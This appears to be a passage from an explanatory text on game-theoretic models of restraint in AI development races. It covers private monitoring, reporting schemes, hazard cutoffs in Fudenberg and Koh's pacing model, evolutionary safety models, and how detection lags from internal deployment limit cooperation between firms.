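Sekiguchi found the first positive result for truly private signals in 1997 and explained it in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2000). Each player randomises once, at the start, between grim trigger and always racing. A then has some reason to believe its first warning, because B may have been racing from the beginning.

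The probability that one player always races must leave the other indifferent between the two strategies. In the running example, this probability is about 8 percent when δ = 0.51 and signals are nearly perfect.

Later warnings are harder to interpret. Suppose A has seen several quarters of restraint and then receives a warning. Either of two single errors could explain it. A's latest signal may be wrong, or B may have received a false alarm about A a quarter earlier and started racing in response. These errors are equally likely if the two developers' signals are equally accurate. B is racing in the second case and under every other explanation, so A is at least 50 percent sure that B is racing. That is well above the 8 percent threshold, so A races.

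At δ = 0.9, however, the threshold is 94 percent and A would ignore the warning. Sekiguchi therefore begins with players who are only just patient enough to cooperate, then extends the result to more patient ones. One way to do this, from Ellison (1994), is to divide the game into separate games and play them in turn. With six games, a warning in one quarter does not affect conduct until six quarters later, and a δ of 0.9 acts like one of 0.9⁶, or 0.53. The developers then average about 8.4 a quarter if their signals are nearly perfect. But they would have to overlook a breach for 18 months and then punish it in one quarter out of every six, which no company would consider sensible.

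### Strategies that work whatever the rival saw

Ely and Välimäki (1999) took another approach, in which A never has to guess what B has seen. Each player randomises throughout the game in a way that keeps the other indifferent between restraining and racing. The table shows the chance that B restrains next quarter under such a strategy, using the running example with δ = 0.9 and assuming at first that the signals are accurate.

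| B's conduct this quarter | No warning about A | Warning about A |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 100% | 33% |
| Raced | 89% | 56% |

Against this strategy, A's total expected payoff is 100 from the start of a quarter in which B restrains, and 90 from the start of one in which B races. If B is restraining, A gains 6 by racing, but this lowers the chance that B restrains next quarter by ⅔, which reduces A's expected future payoff by ⅔ × 10 × 0.9, or 6. If B is racing, A gains 3 by racing as well, but this lowers the chance that B returns to restraint by ⅓, which reduces A's expected future payoff by 3. A is indifferent between racing and restraining in both cases, so it is willing to follow the same table, which makes B indifferent too.

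Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, call an equilibrium belief-free if each player's strategy remains optimal whatever that player believes about the other's private history. They found that such strategies are too limited to give a folk theorem in most games other than the prisoner's dilemma.

Ely and Välimäki's folk theorem requires patient players and nearly accurate signals, though the signals may be independent. With noisier signals, players must be more patient and can earn less. Suppose each developer privately observes a sign that appears in 10 percent of quarters if its rival restrains and in 50 percent if it races. A table of this kind then exists only if δ is at least about 0.95, compared with 0.77 for grim trigger with a public sign of the same quality. The developers average at most 8.5, the same maximum as when both are punished after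 a public sign.

Indifference makes these strategies fragile. If B follows the table above but A's discount factor is 0.89 instead of 0.9, A prefers to race in every quarter. If it is 0.91, A prefers to restrain in every quarter, even after a warning, so A would not punish B for a breach. This explains the earlier result by Cavounidis and colleagues that only constant defection is robust when private signals are independent, though they concede that independence is a special case.

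Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, identified a related weakness. Always racing gives a developer the same payoff as following the table if its rival follows the table, and a higher payoff if its rival always races. So A should race too if it has even a slight suspicion that B always races. Under grim trigger with perfect monitoring, A's suspicion would have to be far stronger before racing became the better choice.

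People do not seem to play belief-free equilibria either. In such an equilibrium, a more accurate warning calls for a milder response, because a breach is more likely to trigger the warning. Heller cites a 2013 experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama in which subjects instead retaliated more severely when their signals were more accurate.

### Long reviews

Players can make up for inaccurate signals by judging many periods together. *The Folk Theorem with Private Monitoring* (Matsushima, 2001) proves a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with independent signals of almost any accuracy, provided the discount factor is close to 1. The players do not need to randomize, because an indifferent player can use its own past signals to choose its action.

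Independent evidence helps here, although it caused the trouble earlier. If A's evidence about B also gave clues about what B had seen of A, A could work out halfway through a review whether it was likely to pass, and change its conduct. According to Jehiel and Samuelson, Sugaya kept the long reviews but found a way to handle correlated signals. Sugaya's *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2022) proves the most general result so far, that the folk theorem holds for almost all two-player games with private monitoring if each player can receive enough different signals. The players don't need to talk to each other or use a public lottery. An earlier version, Sugaya (2012), covers any number of players.

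Even so, the players must be patient enough, and each must expect the others to follow the same elaborate plan. Developers that never discussed it would have little chance of arriving at it.

### Reporting what each developer has seen

Developers could all publicly announce their evidence at the end of each quarter, so that everyone knows when a punishment is due. This works only if no developer has a reason to lie. If B's report of a warning starts a race between A and B, B loses too and may keep quiet, but if the report makes A compensate B, B may invent a warning.

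With three developers, the payment can go to somebody else. Suppose A pays 15 to C whenever B reports a warning about A, using the same 10 and 50 percent sign. As before, the payment cancels A's gain from a breach, but now B's own payoff is the same whatever it reports. If C's reports decide what B pays to A, and A's reports decide what C pays to B, all three still average 10. (B and C could of course agree to accuse A falsely and share the money.)

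*Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Compte, 1998) and *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Kandori and Matsushima, 1998) proved folk theorems for games with such reports. As Heller describes these equilibria, players strictly prefer to act as agreed but are indifferent between telling the truth and lying.

Compte also showed that players can reduce the cost of deterrence by delaying their reports. Suppose there are two developers, and any penalty goes to a charity, so neither profits from accusing the other. If they report every quarter, each pays 15 after a warning and averages 8.5 a quarter. If they report every two quarters, and a developer pays only when both quarters produced a warning, the chance of paying is 1 percent under restraint and 5 percent after a single quarter's breach. The penalty must be 150 to deter a breach, but each developer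 expects to pay 1.5 every two quarters instead of every quarter, so it averages 9.25 a quarter.

The evidence must stay secret until the end of the review, like the reassuring news in the earlier example. This gives private evidence one advantage over public evidence, because its holder can choose when to reveal it.

Developers' patience limits how far they can take this. A developer will accept the penalty of 150 only if refusing would leave it worse off, and if refusal starts a permanent race, that requires a discount factor δ of about 0.97. With four-quarter reports, the average rises to about 9.6, but the penalty rises to 15,000 and the required δ to about 0.9996. Compte showed that two players can almost always approximate an efficient outcome, but companies with quarterly discount factors near 0.9 would fall far short of it with this method.

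Evidence is also weaker when the suspect itself reports it. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that their limit on cooperation becomes tighter when players report their own signals, because a player that cheats can also falsify its report. B's internal records of compute use would be excellent evidence about B, but B can falsify them when it commits a breach.

### Rumours about chips and hiring

The early models, as Aoyagi (2005) notes, assume that players make their reports publicly and at the same time. Developers could imitate this by sending sealed reports to a clerk, who opens them together at the end of each quarter. The clerk would check nothing, so this would not be verification. (It would still be an exchange of information between competitors, which antitrust law may not allow.)

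Reports about compute would be easier to check than reports about hiring. Several developers buy chips from the same suppliers, so A and C may both hear about a large order by B. They can then compare reports, and a developer that often reports orders nobody else has heard of will lose credibility. Hiring is more private. If three of A's engineers leave to work on training at B, C may never find out independently, so it can't tell an honest report by A from a complaint about losing staff.

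The models also assume that sending a message does the sender no harm. In practice, A may expose an informant by reporting a chip order, or reveal how closely it follows B's suppliers. When a scheme makes A indifferent between telling the truth and lying, even a small harm of this kind is enough to keep A silent. The developers could offset it with a small reward for matching reports, but this would work only for evidence that more than one of them is likely to have.

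Reports also take time to spread through a network like the one in Benso's model. For five players in a ring, the procedure that protects the group against false messages takes 14 rounds, even though neighbours see each other's actions exactly. At one round a quarter, this would take three and a half years. Developers could send messages far more often than once a quarter, but they would still need to agree on the procedure beforehand.

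These theorems show that separate evidence does not rule out restraint in principle, but they are a poor guide to what a company should do. The illustrative quarterly δ of 0.89 from earlier is below the 0.95 that the belief-free strategy needs with the noisy sign. Choosing a pace every month would raise δ but leave less evidence in each period. A board that raced a third of the time after a clean quarter could claim to be following an agreed lottery, and its rivals could not check. Shigenaka, Yamamoto and colleagues conclude in *Achieving Sustainable Cooperation in Generalized Prisoner's Dilemma with Observation Errors* that existing work shows how to sustain cooperation with private errors only in ideal situations.

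Talking looks more useful than any known silent strategy. Heller argues that the known ways of cooperating without communication are all unstable in the prisoner's dilemma when signals are independent, while the equilibria with reports are stable in a weak sense. An undiscovered silent strategy might still do better.

Jehiel and Samuelson suggest that people may manage to cooperate by reasoning more crudely than these theorems assume. In their model, players look at a record of similar games between other people, which shows what everyone did but not what they saw. In one small example, players cooperated 5 times out of 8 when no one had defected before, and 1 time out of 4 when someone had. Someone who relies on these averages expects a defection to bring retaliation, even if the rival is unlikely to notice it, and this mistaken belief can sustain cooperation. But a developer deciding whether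 to act on a rumour about a rival's data centre has hardly any past cases to average.

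## Restraint when capability accumulates and raises a shared risk

So far, A and B have faced the same payoffs every quarter, whatever they did before. In an AI race, however, a developer that races for a quarter keeps what it has built, and if it then returns to restraint, it stays ahead until its rival catches up. The capability both have built up also affects how dangerous the next quarter is. A bad enough disaster would end everyone's profits and leave no later quarters in which to punish anybody.

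An AI race is a dynamic game. The developers' choices change a state (how capable each of them is and how far safety work has come), which determines their later payoffs. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses such a game between two firms that care only about profit, to find when they would slow down to a safe pace without government intervention.

### A race with a moving safety threshold

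At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm that pauses can restart, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping was permanent. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so it never falls.

A safety threshold is the highest capability that alignment research and institutions can cope with. It advances at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a chance λ per unit of time (the hazard rate) of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. This rate may increase with the distance above the threshold. A pause removes the risk only once the threshold catches up. Pacing means staying exactly on the threshold by developing at speed g.

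Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ),

where Aᵢ is its own capability, Aⱼ is its rival's, and α > β > 0. A firm's own progress raises its profit, its rival's progress lowers it, and equal progress by both raises it at the rate α − β. The firms' discount rate r must exceed α − β, because otherwise a race without a disaster would be infinitely valuable.

In this example, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If one unit of time is ten years, profits grow by about 10 percent a year when both firms race and 5 percent a year when both pace.

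### The two cutoffs

If the firms start level on the threshold, with profits of 1 per unit of time, pacing forever is worth

1 / [r − g(α − β)]

to each of them, and racing forever is worth

1 / [r − (α − β) + λ].

The hazard works like extra discounting, because a firm receives a later profit only if no disaster has happened by then. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. That threshold is 0.5 here.

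A firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. When both slow down, each faces a weaker rival, which makes up for part of its lost growth. If the rival keeps racing, the firm loses the full (1 − g)α, or 1.0.

Theorem 1 in Fudenberg and Koh's paper shows that these two cutoffs divide races into three kinds. It covers Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's strategy depends only on the current state and is a best reply from every state. If the hazard increases with distance, the theorem uses the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give a race from the threshold the same value. The table uses r = 3, or 30 percent a year on the ten-year scale.

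| Hazard (λ) | Value of racing forever | Value of pacing forever | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.40 | Both racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing, but not racing in every state |

When the hazard is below 0.5, pacing is worth less to each firm than racing. A firm can secure at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does, so no threat can keep it pacing.

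When the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1.0, each firm wants to pace if its rival will pace, and to race if its rival will race regardless. Both prefer the equilibrium in which they pace, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and a firm on the threshold has a small lead over a rival that always races. The leader gets 0.3448 times its initial profit rate if it races immediately, and 0.3396 times that rate if it paces until the rival catches up and then races. Pacing first therefore reduces its payoff by only about 1.5 percent, though the loss would be larger with a bigger lead or a lower hazard.

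Above 1.0, racing in every state is no longer an equilibrium. A firm with a lead over a racing rival gains by holding at the threshold for a while, because escaping the hazard is worth more than the part of its lead it loses.

Firms that are already too far above the threshold will not pause, even if the hazard is high. With λ = 1.2 and r = 3, firms that are level with each other pause only if safety will catch up within about 0.19 units of time, or just under two years. If it would take longer, they race forever, because by pausing they would give up growth and still face the same danger in the meantime. Restraint may therefore have to begin before the frontier gets far ahead of safety.

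The cutoffs also depend on how profitable racing is. If one unit of time were one year instead of ten, joint racing would multiply profits by 2.7 every year. Pacing would then be worth as much as racing only if the hazard reached 0.5 a year, or about a 39 percent chance of disaster within a year.

### Grim trigger in the dynamic game

Proposition 3 applies grim trigger to this game. The firms may have different profit functions, as long as each firm's own progress raises its profit at a proportional rate of at least α and its rival's progress never raises that profit. The values of racing and pacing must be finite, and the hazard must never exceed (1 − g)α.

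If the firms start with equal capability, at the threshold, permanent joint pacing is the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if, at every capability they will reach, each firm does at least as well when all firms pace forever from that point as when all race forever. When this condition holds, the firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if any firm stops pacing.

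This punishment is credible because the limit on the hazard means that even a firm with a lead does best to race if its rival races. The race is also the harshest punishment available, as in the running example.

Unlike the earlier condition for restraint, this one has no temptation payoff. In this model, firms see each other's capability continuously and respond at once, so a breach brings no head start. All that matters is whether joint restraint beats a joint race, which is also what the earlier condition comes down to as δ approaches 1. (If rivals see a new capability only once it is deployed, a racer does get a head start, and Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain.)

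In the constant-hazard example, this grim trigger works for any λ from 0.5 to 1.0. At 1.2, a permanent race is no longer a credible threat from every state, because a firm with a lead would rather slow down for a while. The firms do not need that threat in the pacing equilibrium of Theorem 1, where a firm that falls behind races only until it catches up. A leader that is only slightly ahead waits for it, and then both pace again. The leader could keep its lead only by racing forever, which is worth less to it than pacing. This response to a breach leaves the innocent firm much better off than a permanent race would.

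### Patience and safety progress

If the hazard is constant, patience does not affect the cutoffs, because a race brings the same extra growth and the same danger at every date. Proposition 1 shows that patience favours pacing when the hazard rises with distance above the threshold. The early part of a race is then profitable and fairly safe, while the dangerous part comes later, and a patient firm gives more weight to later outcomes.

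In the next table, the hazard starts at zero and rises by 6.4 for each unit above the threshold. The other numbers are unchanged, so the cutoffs are still 0.5 and 1.0.

| Discount rate (r) | Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.47 | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| 3 | 0.90 | Both racing and pacing |
| 1.5 | 1.26 | Pacing, but not racing in every state |

Theorem 1 does not settle whether firms facing a low hazard could sustain some other kind of restraint with strategies that depend on past conduct. According to Theorem 2(a), they cannot if they also discount the future enough. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and

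r + effective hazard > (α² + β²) / (α − β),

then firms that start level on the threshold race forever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. The right-hand side is 5 in this example, so the firms with r = 7 meet both conditions. Each firm can guarantee itself the racing payoff, and under these conditions no path gives the pair more in total than racing does. Any other path would leave at least one firm with less than it could guarantee itself.

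The theorem needs heavy discounting because the firms' combined profits are higher when one is far ahead. A firm with a capability of 2 and a rival with 0 together earn about 55, compared with about 15 for two firms with a capability of 2. Patient firms might exploit this by taking turns in the lead. With a constant hazard of 0.3 and r = 3, the left-hand side is only 3.3, so the theorem does not exclude this, although permanent joint pacing is still impossible.

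Proposition 2 shows that firms can sometimes do better by taking turns than by pacing. It applies when a constant hazard lies between the two cutoffs and r + λ < α, for example with λ = 0.6 and r = 1.2. One firm races for a long period while the other waits, then they swap. Any departure starts a permanent race, and this threat can sustain taking turns as well as pacing. Taking turns was worth less than joint restraint in the running example, but here it can be worth more to both firms, even though it exposes them to disaster and pacing does not.

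Theorem 2(b) puts an upper limit on the probability of disaster in any equilibrium, provided that r > α, g > 0.5 and both firms start at the threshold. A firm that pauses is partly protected because a disaster would end its rival's profits too, and this guarantees it a minimum payoff. An outcome with too much risk would give the firms less than that on average, so it can't be an equilibrium. The limit is never higher than the risk of a perpetual race, but it may not be much lower.

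Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because the firms then give up less growth by staying on the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs for a constant hazard fall to 0.25 and 0.5. But when the hazard increases steadily with distance ahead of the threshold, a race can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, because a racing firm then pulls ahead of the threshold only slowly.

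Safety work that makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold has the opposite effect. In the running example, suppose the hazard is 0.8 and the firms are pacing, so they face no risk. A new technique halves the hazard to 0.4 but does not move the threshold. Racing is now worth more than pacing, so the firms race and face a hazard of 0.4 instead of none.

### Races in which strategies spread by success

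Firms might copy whatever has worked for others instead of calculating an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies this with evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread through a population as players imitate more successful players. Pairs of developers race over multiple rounds for a large prize and share a smaller benefit each round. Safe development has a cost. Unsafe development is s times as fast, but a developer that is always unsafe has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

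Each developer is always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer starts safely and then copies its rival's last move. Against a rival that is always unsafe, it acts as it would under grim trigger.

When the prize is close and dominates the payoffs, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p > 1 − 1/s. But imitation favours safety only if p > 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When p is between them, most developers end up unsafe, although everyone would be better off if all were safe. With five developers in each race instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent.

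Adding the conditionally safe strategy does not change this. By the time a conditionally safe developer responds, its unsafe rival is half a round ahead. Both then develop at the same speed, so the unsafe developer keeps its lead and wins the whole prize.

Conditional safety works much better when the prize is so far off that the benefits from each round matter most, because the race then resembles an ordinary repeated game. With the payoffs that Han and colleagues use and no outside detection of unsafe conduct, imitation favours the always-safe strategy over the unsafe one only if the risk of disaster is above 64 percent, but it favours the conditionally safe strategy over the unsafe one if the risk is above 25 percent.

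These thresholds assume that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. If it also wipes out the safe rival's gains, the 25 percent threshold rises to 50 percent. In Han and colleagues' model, an unsafe developer already loses everything in a disaster, so extending the damage to its rival only makes safety less rewarding. This is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms hold back because a disaster would hit both of them, since in either model its own loss deters a racing firm.

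*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) tests a stronger response than conditional safety in the short race. Some developers stay safe but slow down a rival after its first unsafe round, which also slows them somewhat. If this brings both to a standstill, the level of risk above which safety prevails falls from 78 to 33 percent, so the conflict between individual and shared interests disappears. The paper's examples of such punishment include reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media and refusing to collaborate, but these would probably not stop a rival completely. Effective punishment that barely slows the punisher can also suppress unsafe development when the risk is so low that the developers would all be better off taking it.

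Han and colleagues also tried rewards that speed up safe rivals. Developers that give these rewards always do worse than safe developers that do not, so they remain rare.

Imitation in a population of 100, the size used in both papers, is a doubtful description of a few large AI companies that can plan ahead and talk to each other. But the reason conditional safety fails in the short race does not depend on an evolutionary model, because a well-informed company would also find that copying an unsafe rival a round late does not win back the prize.

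### Relaxing the assumptions

Fudenberg and Koh's firms have the same top speed and discount rate, and in the main model the same profit function. Differences in patience could easily prevent pacing. With the increasing hazard from the example, a firm with r = 1.5 would be willing to pace, but one with r = 7 would do better by racing, whatever its rival did. A difference in top speed would matter too, because a breach might leave a much faster firm with a lead that its rival would take years to close.

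In the model, the firms also know the hazard and exactly where the threshold is. If one firm believes the hazard is 1.2 and the other believes it is 0.3, the second will race, even if the first has good reason for its estimate. There may also be no completely safe pace. If a hazard of 0.3 remains even on the threshold, the hazard from racing must reach 0.8 to make pacing worth as much as a hazard of 0.5 would if pacing were completely safe, because only the difference between the two hazards counts.

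The model assumes that safety progress doesn't depend on what the firms do. But AI companies do much of the safety research themselves, and some of it may need the most capable models. If holding back reduced g from 0.5 to 0.25, the lower cutoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. But firms that slowed down could also move staff and computing power to safety work, which would raise g and make pacing easier to sustain.

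The firms count a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms also counted any of the harm to society. Suppose that owners count the loss of their own firm plus a further loss equal to the value of a pacing firm with the same current profits. With r = 3 and a constant hazard, pacing then beats racing once the hazard exceeds 0.25 instead of 0.5. Owners could easily count a threat to their own lives as a further loss of that size or more. But if they would survive the disaster, limited liability generally caps shareholders' losses at what they invested, however much harm the company does to others.

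## When a rival's conduct is discovered late

In the pacing model, a firm that starts racing gets no head start, because its rival sees the change at once and races too. But an AI developer could train a stronger model and use it internally for months before anyone outside knew. The detection lag is the time between when a developer changes its conduct and when its rivals find out. A long lag gives a developer that stops holding back more time to benefit, and it prolongs the losses of any rival that still is.

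### The longest lag that restraint can survive

Suppose rivals discover every breach, but only after L periods, and then race forever. A developer that has started racing has no reason to stop before then, because the lasting race will come anyway. It gets T for L periods and P ever after, which is worth as much as a constant payoff of

(1 − δᴸ)T + δᴸP.

Restraint pays at least as well when R is no smaller than this, or

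δᴸ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The right-hand side is the familiar critical discount factor, but it now applies to δᴸ instead of δ. The table gives the longest lag that meets the condition for A and B (threshold 0.5) and for the laggard C (threshold 0.75).

| Annual δ | Longest lag for A and B | Longest lag for C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.63 | 18 months | 7.5 months |
| 0.6 | 16 months | 6.8 months |
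| 0.25 | 6 months | 2.5 months |

The second row uses the annual discount factor of the example company from earlier. On these numbers, A and B would keep holding back with a lag of a year, but C would not. A milder slowdown can work with a longer lag. The earlier version, worth 9.5 to each developer and 13 to a lone racer, raises the longest workable lag from 16 months to 22 at an annual δ of 0.6.

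The detection lag that restraint can survive shrinks quickly if hidden racing can win the race outright. With a quarterly δ of 0.9 and a decisive lead worth 100 a quarter, restraint survives a lag of six quarters if there is no chance of such a lead. It survives a lag of only three quarters if each quarter of lone racing has a 1 percent chance of producing one, and only one quarter if the chance is 3 percent.

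A lag also makes it riskier to restrain first. Suppose again that A thinks B either plays grim trigger or always races, and that a decisive lead is impossible. If A learns what B is doing within a quarter, restraint is worth trying when there is at least a 6 percent chance that B plays grim trigger. That chance must be at least 36 percent with a lag of four quarters, and 79 percent with six. The threshold rises because A gets 1 instead of 4 for longer if B is racing, and because A gains less from restraint if B plays grim trigger, since A could have exploited B for longer by racing.

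### Evidence that arrives at different times

The rule assumes that all rivals discover a breach at the same time. In practice, A might hear of it in March and C in July, and neither would know what the other had heard. As with private evidence, a developer then hesitates to start a race its rivals may not be expecting.

In *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2014) solve this problem by having everyone wait for the evidence before responding. Suppose all evidence about a period arrives at most K periods late. As in Ellison's method, the players divide the game into separate games and play them in turn, here using K + 1 games called threads. If evidence can arrive up to three quarters late, there are four threads, one for each quarter of the calendar year. What a developer did in the first quarter affects how the others behave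 only in the first quarters of later years, when everybody has seen the evidence and nobody has to guess.

A plain promise to wait a year before responding would work less well. A developer that learned early that B was racing would know a lasting race was coming and would want to start racing immediately. Under the threads, a breach in one quarter of the year leaves restraint in the other three intact, so the developer doesn't have this reason to start immediately.

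Each thread is an ordinary repeated game with no lag and a discount factor of δᴷ⁺¹. If players can sustain some payoffs without a lag whenever δ exceeds a threshold, they can sustain them with the lag whenever δᴷ⁺¹ exceeds it. In the running example with four threads, δ must be at least 0.84 a quarter. The theorem also holds for noisy evidence, where the lag raises an already high requirement. Without a lag, δ had to be at least 0.77 to sustain restraint using the public warning sign that appears in 10 percent of quarters under restraint and 50 percent after a breach. If the sign can arrive three quarters late, δ must be at least about 0.94, which is above the illustrative company's 0.89.

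Evidence about a secret training run may arrive after any length of time, or never. Fudenberg and colleagues show that two sufficiently patient players can still sustain any payoffs above their minmax by a margin, as long as the evidence is almost perfect when it arrives and rarely fails to arrive. Noisy public evidence requires more. The players must be able to exchange messages without delay, and a player that has waited a long time without seeing the evidence must think it very likely that somebody else has seen it. Otherwise it could invent a report with little fear of contradiction. A breach that stays hidden from the whole industry for years does not meet the last condition.

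All of these results also assume that evidence of a player's conduct shows when it took place. In the paper's example, two friends send each other gifts by post, and the postmarks show when each made an effort. A new AI model carries no reliable evidence of when it was developed. If B releases a surprisingly strong model in December, A may not be able to tell whether B broke the bargain in spring or in autumn, or trained the model before the bargain began.

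Detection lags may also differ between pairs of developers. If C shares a chip supplier with B, it may hear of B's orders months before A does. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) extends the folk theorem to fixed delays of this kind, though in one of its examples the delays shrink the set of equilibria at some discount factors. Patient players can sustain restraint despite uneven delays, but the delays may prevent it among players who are only just patient enough.

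### The gap between internal and released models

The most obvious source of delay is the time between a developer's first use of a model and its release. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) recounts. That was in 2022 and 2023, when a company could do much less with an unreleased model than it can now. More recently, Anthropic used its Mythos model widely inside the company during the later stages of its development, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

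Six months would be well within the limit for A and B in the second row of the table. But a breach begins when training starts, so if the training run took another six months, rivals would find out after a year, which is too late for C. If the developer never released the model, the breach could stay hidden until somebody leaked it.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and 20 percent expected public release. An internal model could speed up its owner's research without helping competitors. Participants also named pressures toward disclosure, including the need to earn money from new capabilities, insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting. The sample is small,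 but the incentive for secrecy matters here because developers may have the least reason to reveal the most valuable breaches.

A release date can also overstate the lag, because rivals may learn about a model before its release. Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for Mythos before releasing it, so rivals knew roughly what it could do. But Anthropic did so by choice, and Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting on internally deployed models. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not specify what they must disclose about the models.

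### Hidden progress in the pacing model

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add this gap between development and deployment to their pacing model. As evidence of the gap, they cite METR's May 2026 risk report on internal AI agents. METR is an organisation that evaluates frontier models. Each firm in the model deploys its AI models a fixed time L after developing them. Until then, its rival cannot see them, and they bring neither profit nor danger. The firms begin by pacing, with their deployed models exactly on the safety threshold.

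Suppose one firm secretly starts racing at date 0. At date L, the first models from its faster programme reach the market, and its rival sees them and starts racing too. But the rival's faster models appear only at date 2L. Between L and 2L, the gap between the two firms' deployed models grows to (1 − g)L, where g is the speed of safety progress and of pacing. The gap never closes, because both firms are then developing at the same top speed.

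Unlike the breach in the running example, which yielded 16 a quarter until it was discovered, racing yields nothing extra while it is hidden. All of the racer's gain comes after discovery, from a lead that the punishment cannot take away.

Proposition 4 distinguishes three cases, using the same two cutoffs for the hazard as before:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), no lag is short enough for joint pacing. Racing is worth more than pacing even when the rival responds immediately.
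- If the effective hazard is at least that high and the hazard always stays below (1 − g)α, the firms can sustain pacing if and only if the lag is no longer than a maximum, L*.
- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing with any lag. Each firm would do best to pace even if its rival never reacted to a breach, so the firms need no threat.

(The proposition does not settle what happens if the effective hazard is between the cutoffs but the actual hazard later rises past the upper one.)

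The maximum lag is easy to calculate when the hazard is a constant λ. Let J be the value of a race in which both firms take part from the beginning, and N the value of racing against a rival that paces forever:

J = 1 / (r − α + β + λ) and N = 1 / (r − α + βg + λ).

A secret breach with lag L is then worth

B(L) = N − (N − J) exp(−L/N).

The value of a breach, B(L), equals J with no lag and approaches N as the lag grows. L* is the lag at which B(L) equals the value of pacing. With the earlier numbers (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5), pacing is worth 0.4. At a hazard of 0.7, J is 0.37 and N is 0.45, so L* is about 0.20.

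| Hazard (λ) | Longest lag (L*) | If one unit of time is ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 11 months |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 2 years |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 3.5 years |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6 years |
| 1.0 or more | no limit | no limit |

The lag that firms can tolerate is very sensitive to the hazard. It increases about sevenfold as the hazard rises from 0.6 to 0.9, so a firm that slightly underestimates the hazard may think a breach is profitable when its rival does not. The length of the time unit matters just as much. If one unit were a year, the limit at a hazard of 0.7 would be less than two and a half months, even though a year of racing would then carry a 50 percent chance of disaster.

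Most of the damage comes from the lead that the racer keeps. At a hazard of 0.7 and a lag of 0.20, the lead makes the racer's profits about 10 percent higher than in a level race, and its rival's about 18 percent lower, for as long as the race lasts. If the rival could close the gap as soon as its response reached the market, the longest tolerable lag would be about 0.51 instead of 0.20.

The threat remains credible. In the middle case, a firm that discovers a breach does best by racing, regardless of what it believes about the models its rival is still hiding. But both firms racing is also an equilibrium, however long discovery takes.

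The assumption that an internal model does nothing until its release is harder to accept. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as upstream of public deployment, since companies use their best systems to speed up the research that produces the next ones. A secret lead would then grow faster than (1 − g)L, and the tolerable lag would be shorter. But an internal model could also cause a disaster before its release. If so, the racer would face the danger before earning anything from its breach, making the breach less attractive.

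### When rivals learn late that a firm has stopped

A delay in discovering a rival's conduct can conceal restraint as well as a breach. *Racing to Ruin*, a July 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, studies this and assumes that a firm that stops development can never restart. In this setting, the danger comes from development, so it ends once both firms have stopped, but they continue to profit from their existing models.

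If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the firms can coordinate easily. Each knows that once the risk is high enough, stopping will lead the other to stop too, and in every equilibrium both have stopped by the time the risk reaches that level.

Suppose news that a firm has stopped takes a random time to arrive. It arrives at a constant rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. Until then, the firm that stopped is in the worst position, because its technology stops improving, its rival's progress reduces its profits, and the rival may still cause a disaster.

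The paper works out how fast the news must be in a simple case. Profits again grow at rate α with a firm's own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's, and the hazard is a constant λ, greater than α. Divide every value by the firm's current profit. If both firms race forever, each gets

1 / (r + λ − α + β).

If one firm stops first, its profits decline at rate β until the news arrives, after which its rival stops and its remaining profits are safe forever. Stopping first is worth

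(r + ω) / [r(r + λ + β + ω)].

This is at least as much as racing forever when

ω ≥ rα / (λ − α + β).

Faster growth and more impatience raise the minimum rate, because growth makes racing more profitable and an impatient firm cares less about safe profits later. A higher hazard and stronger competition lower it, because both reduce the value of a permanent race more than that of a temporary wait.

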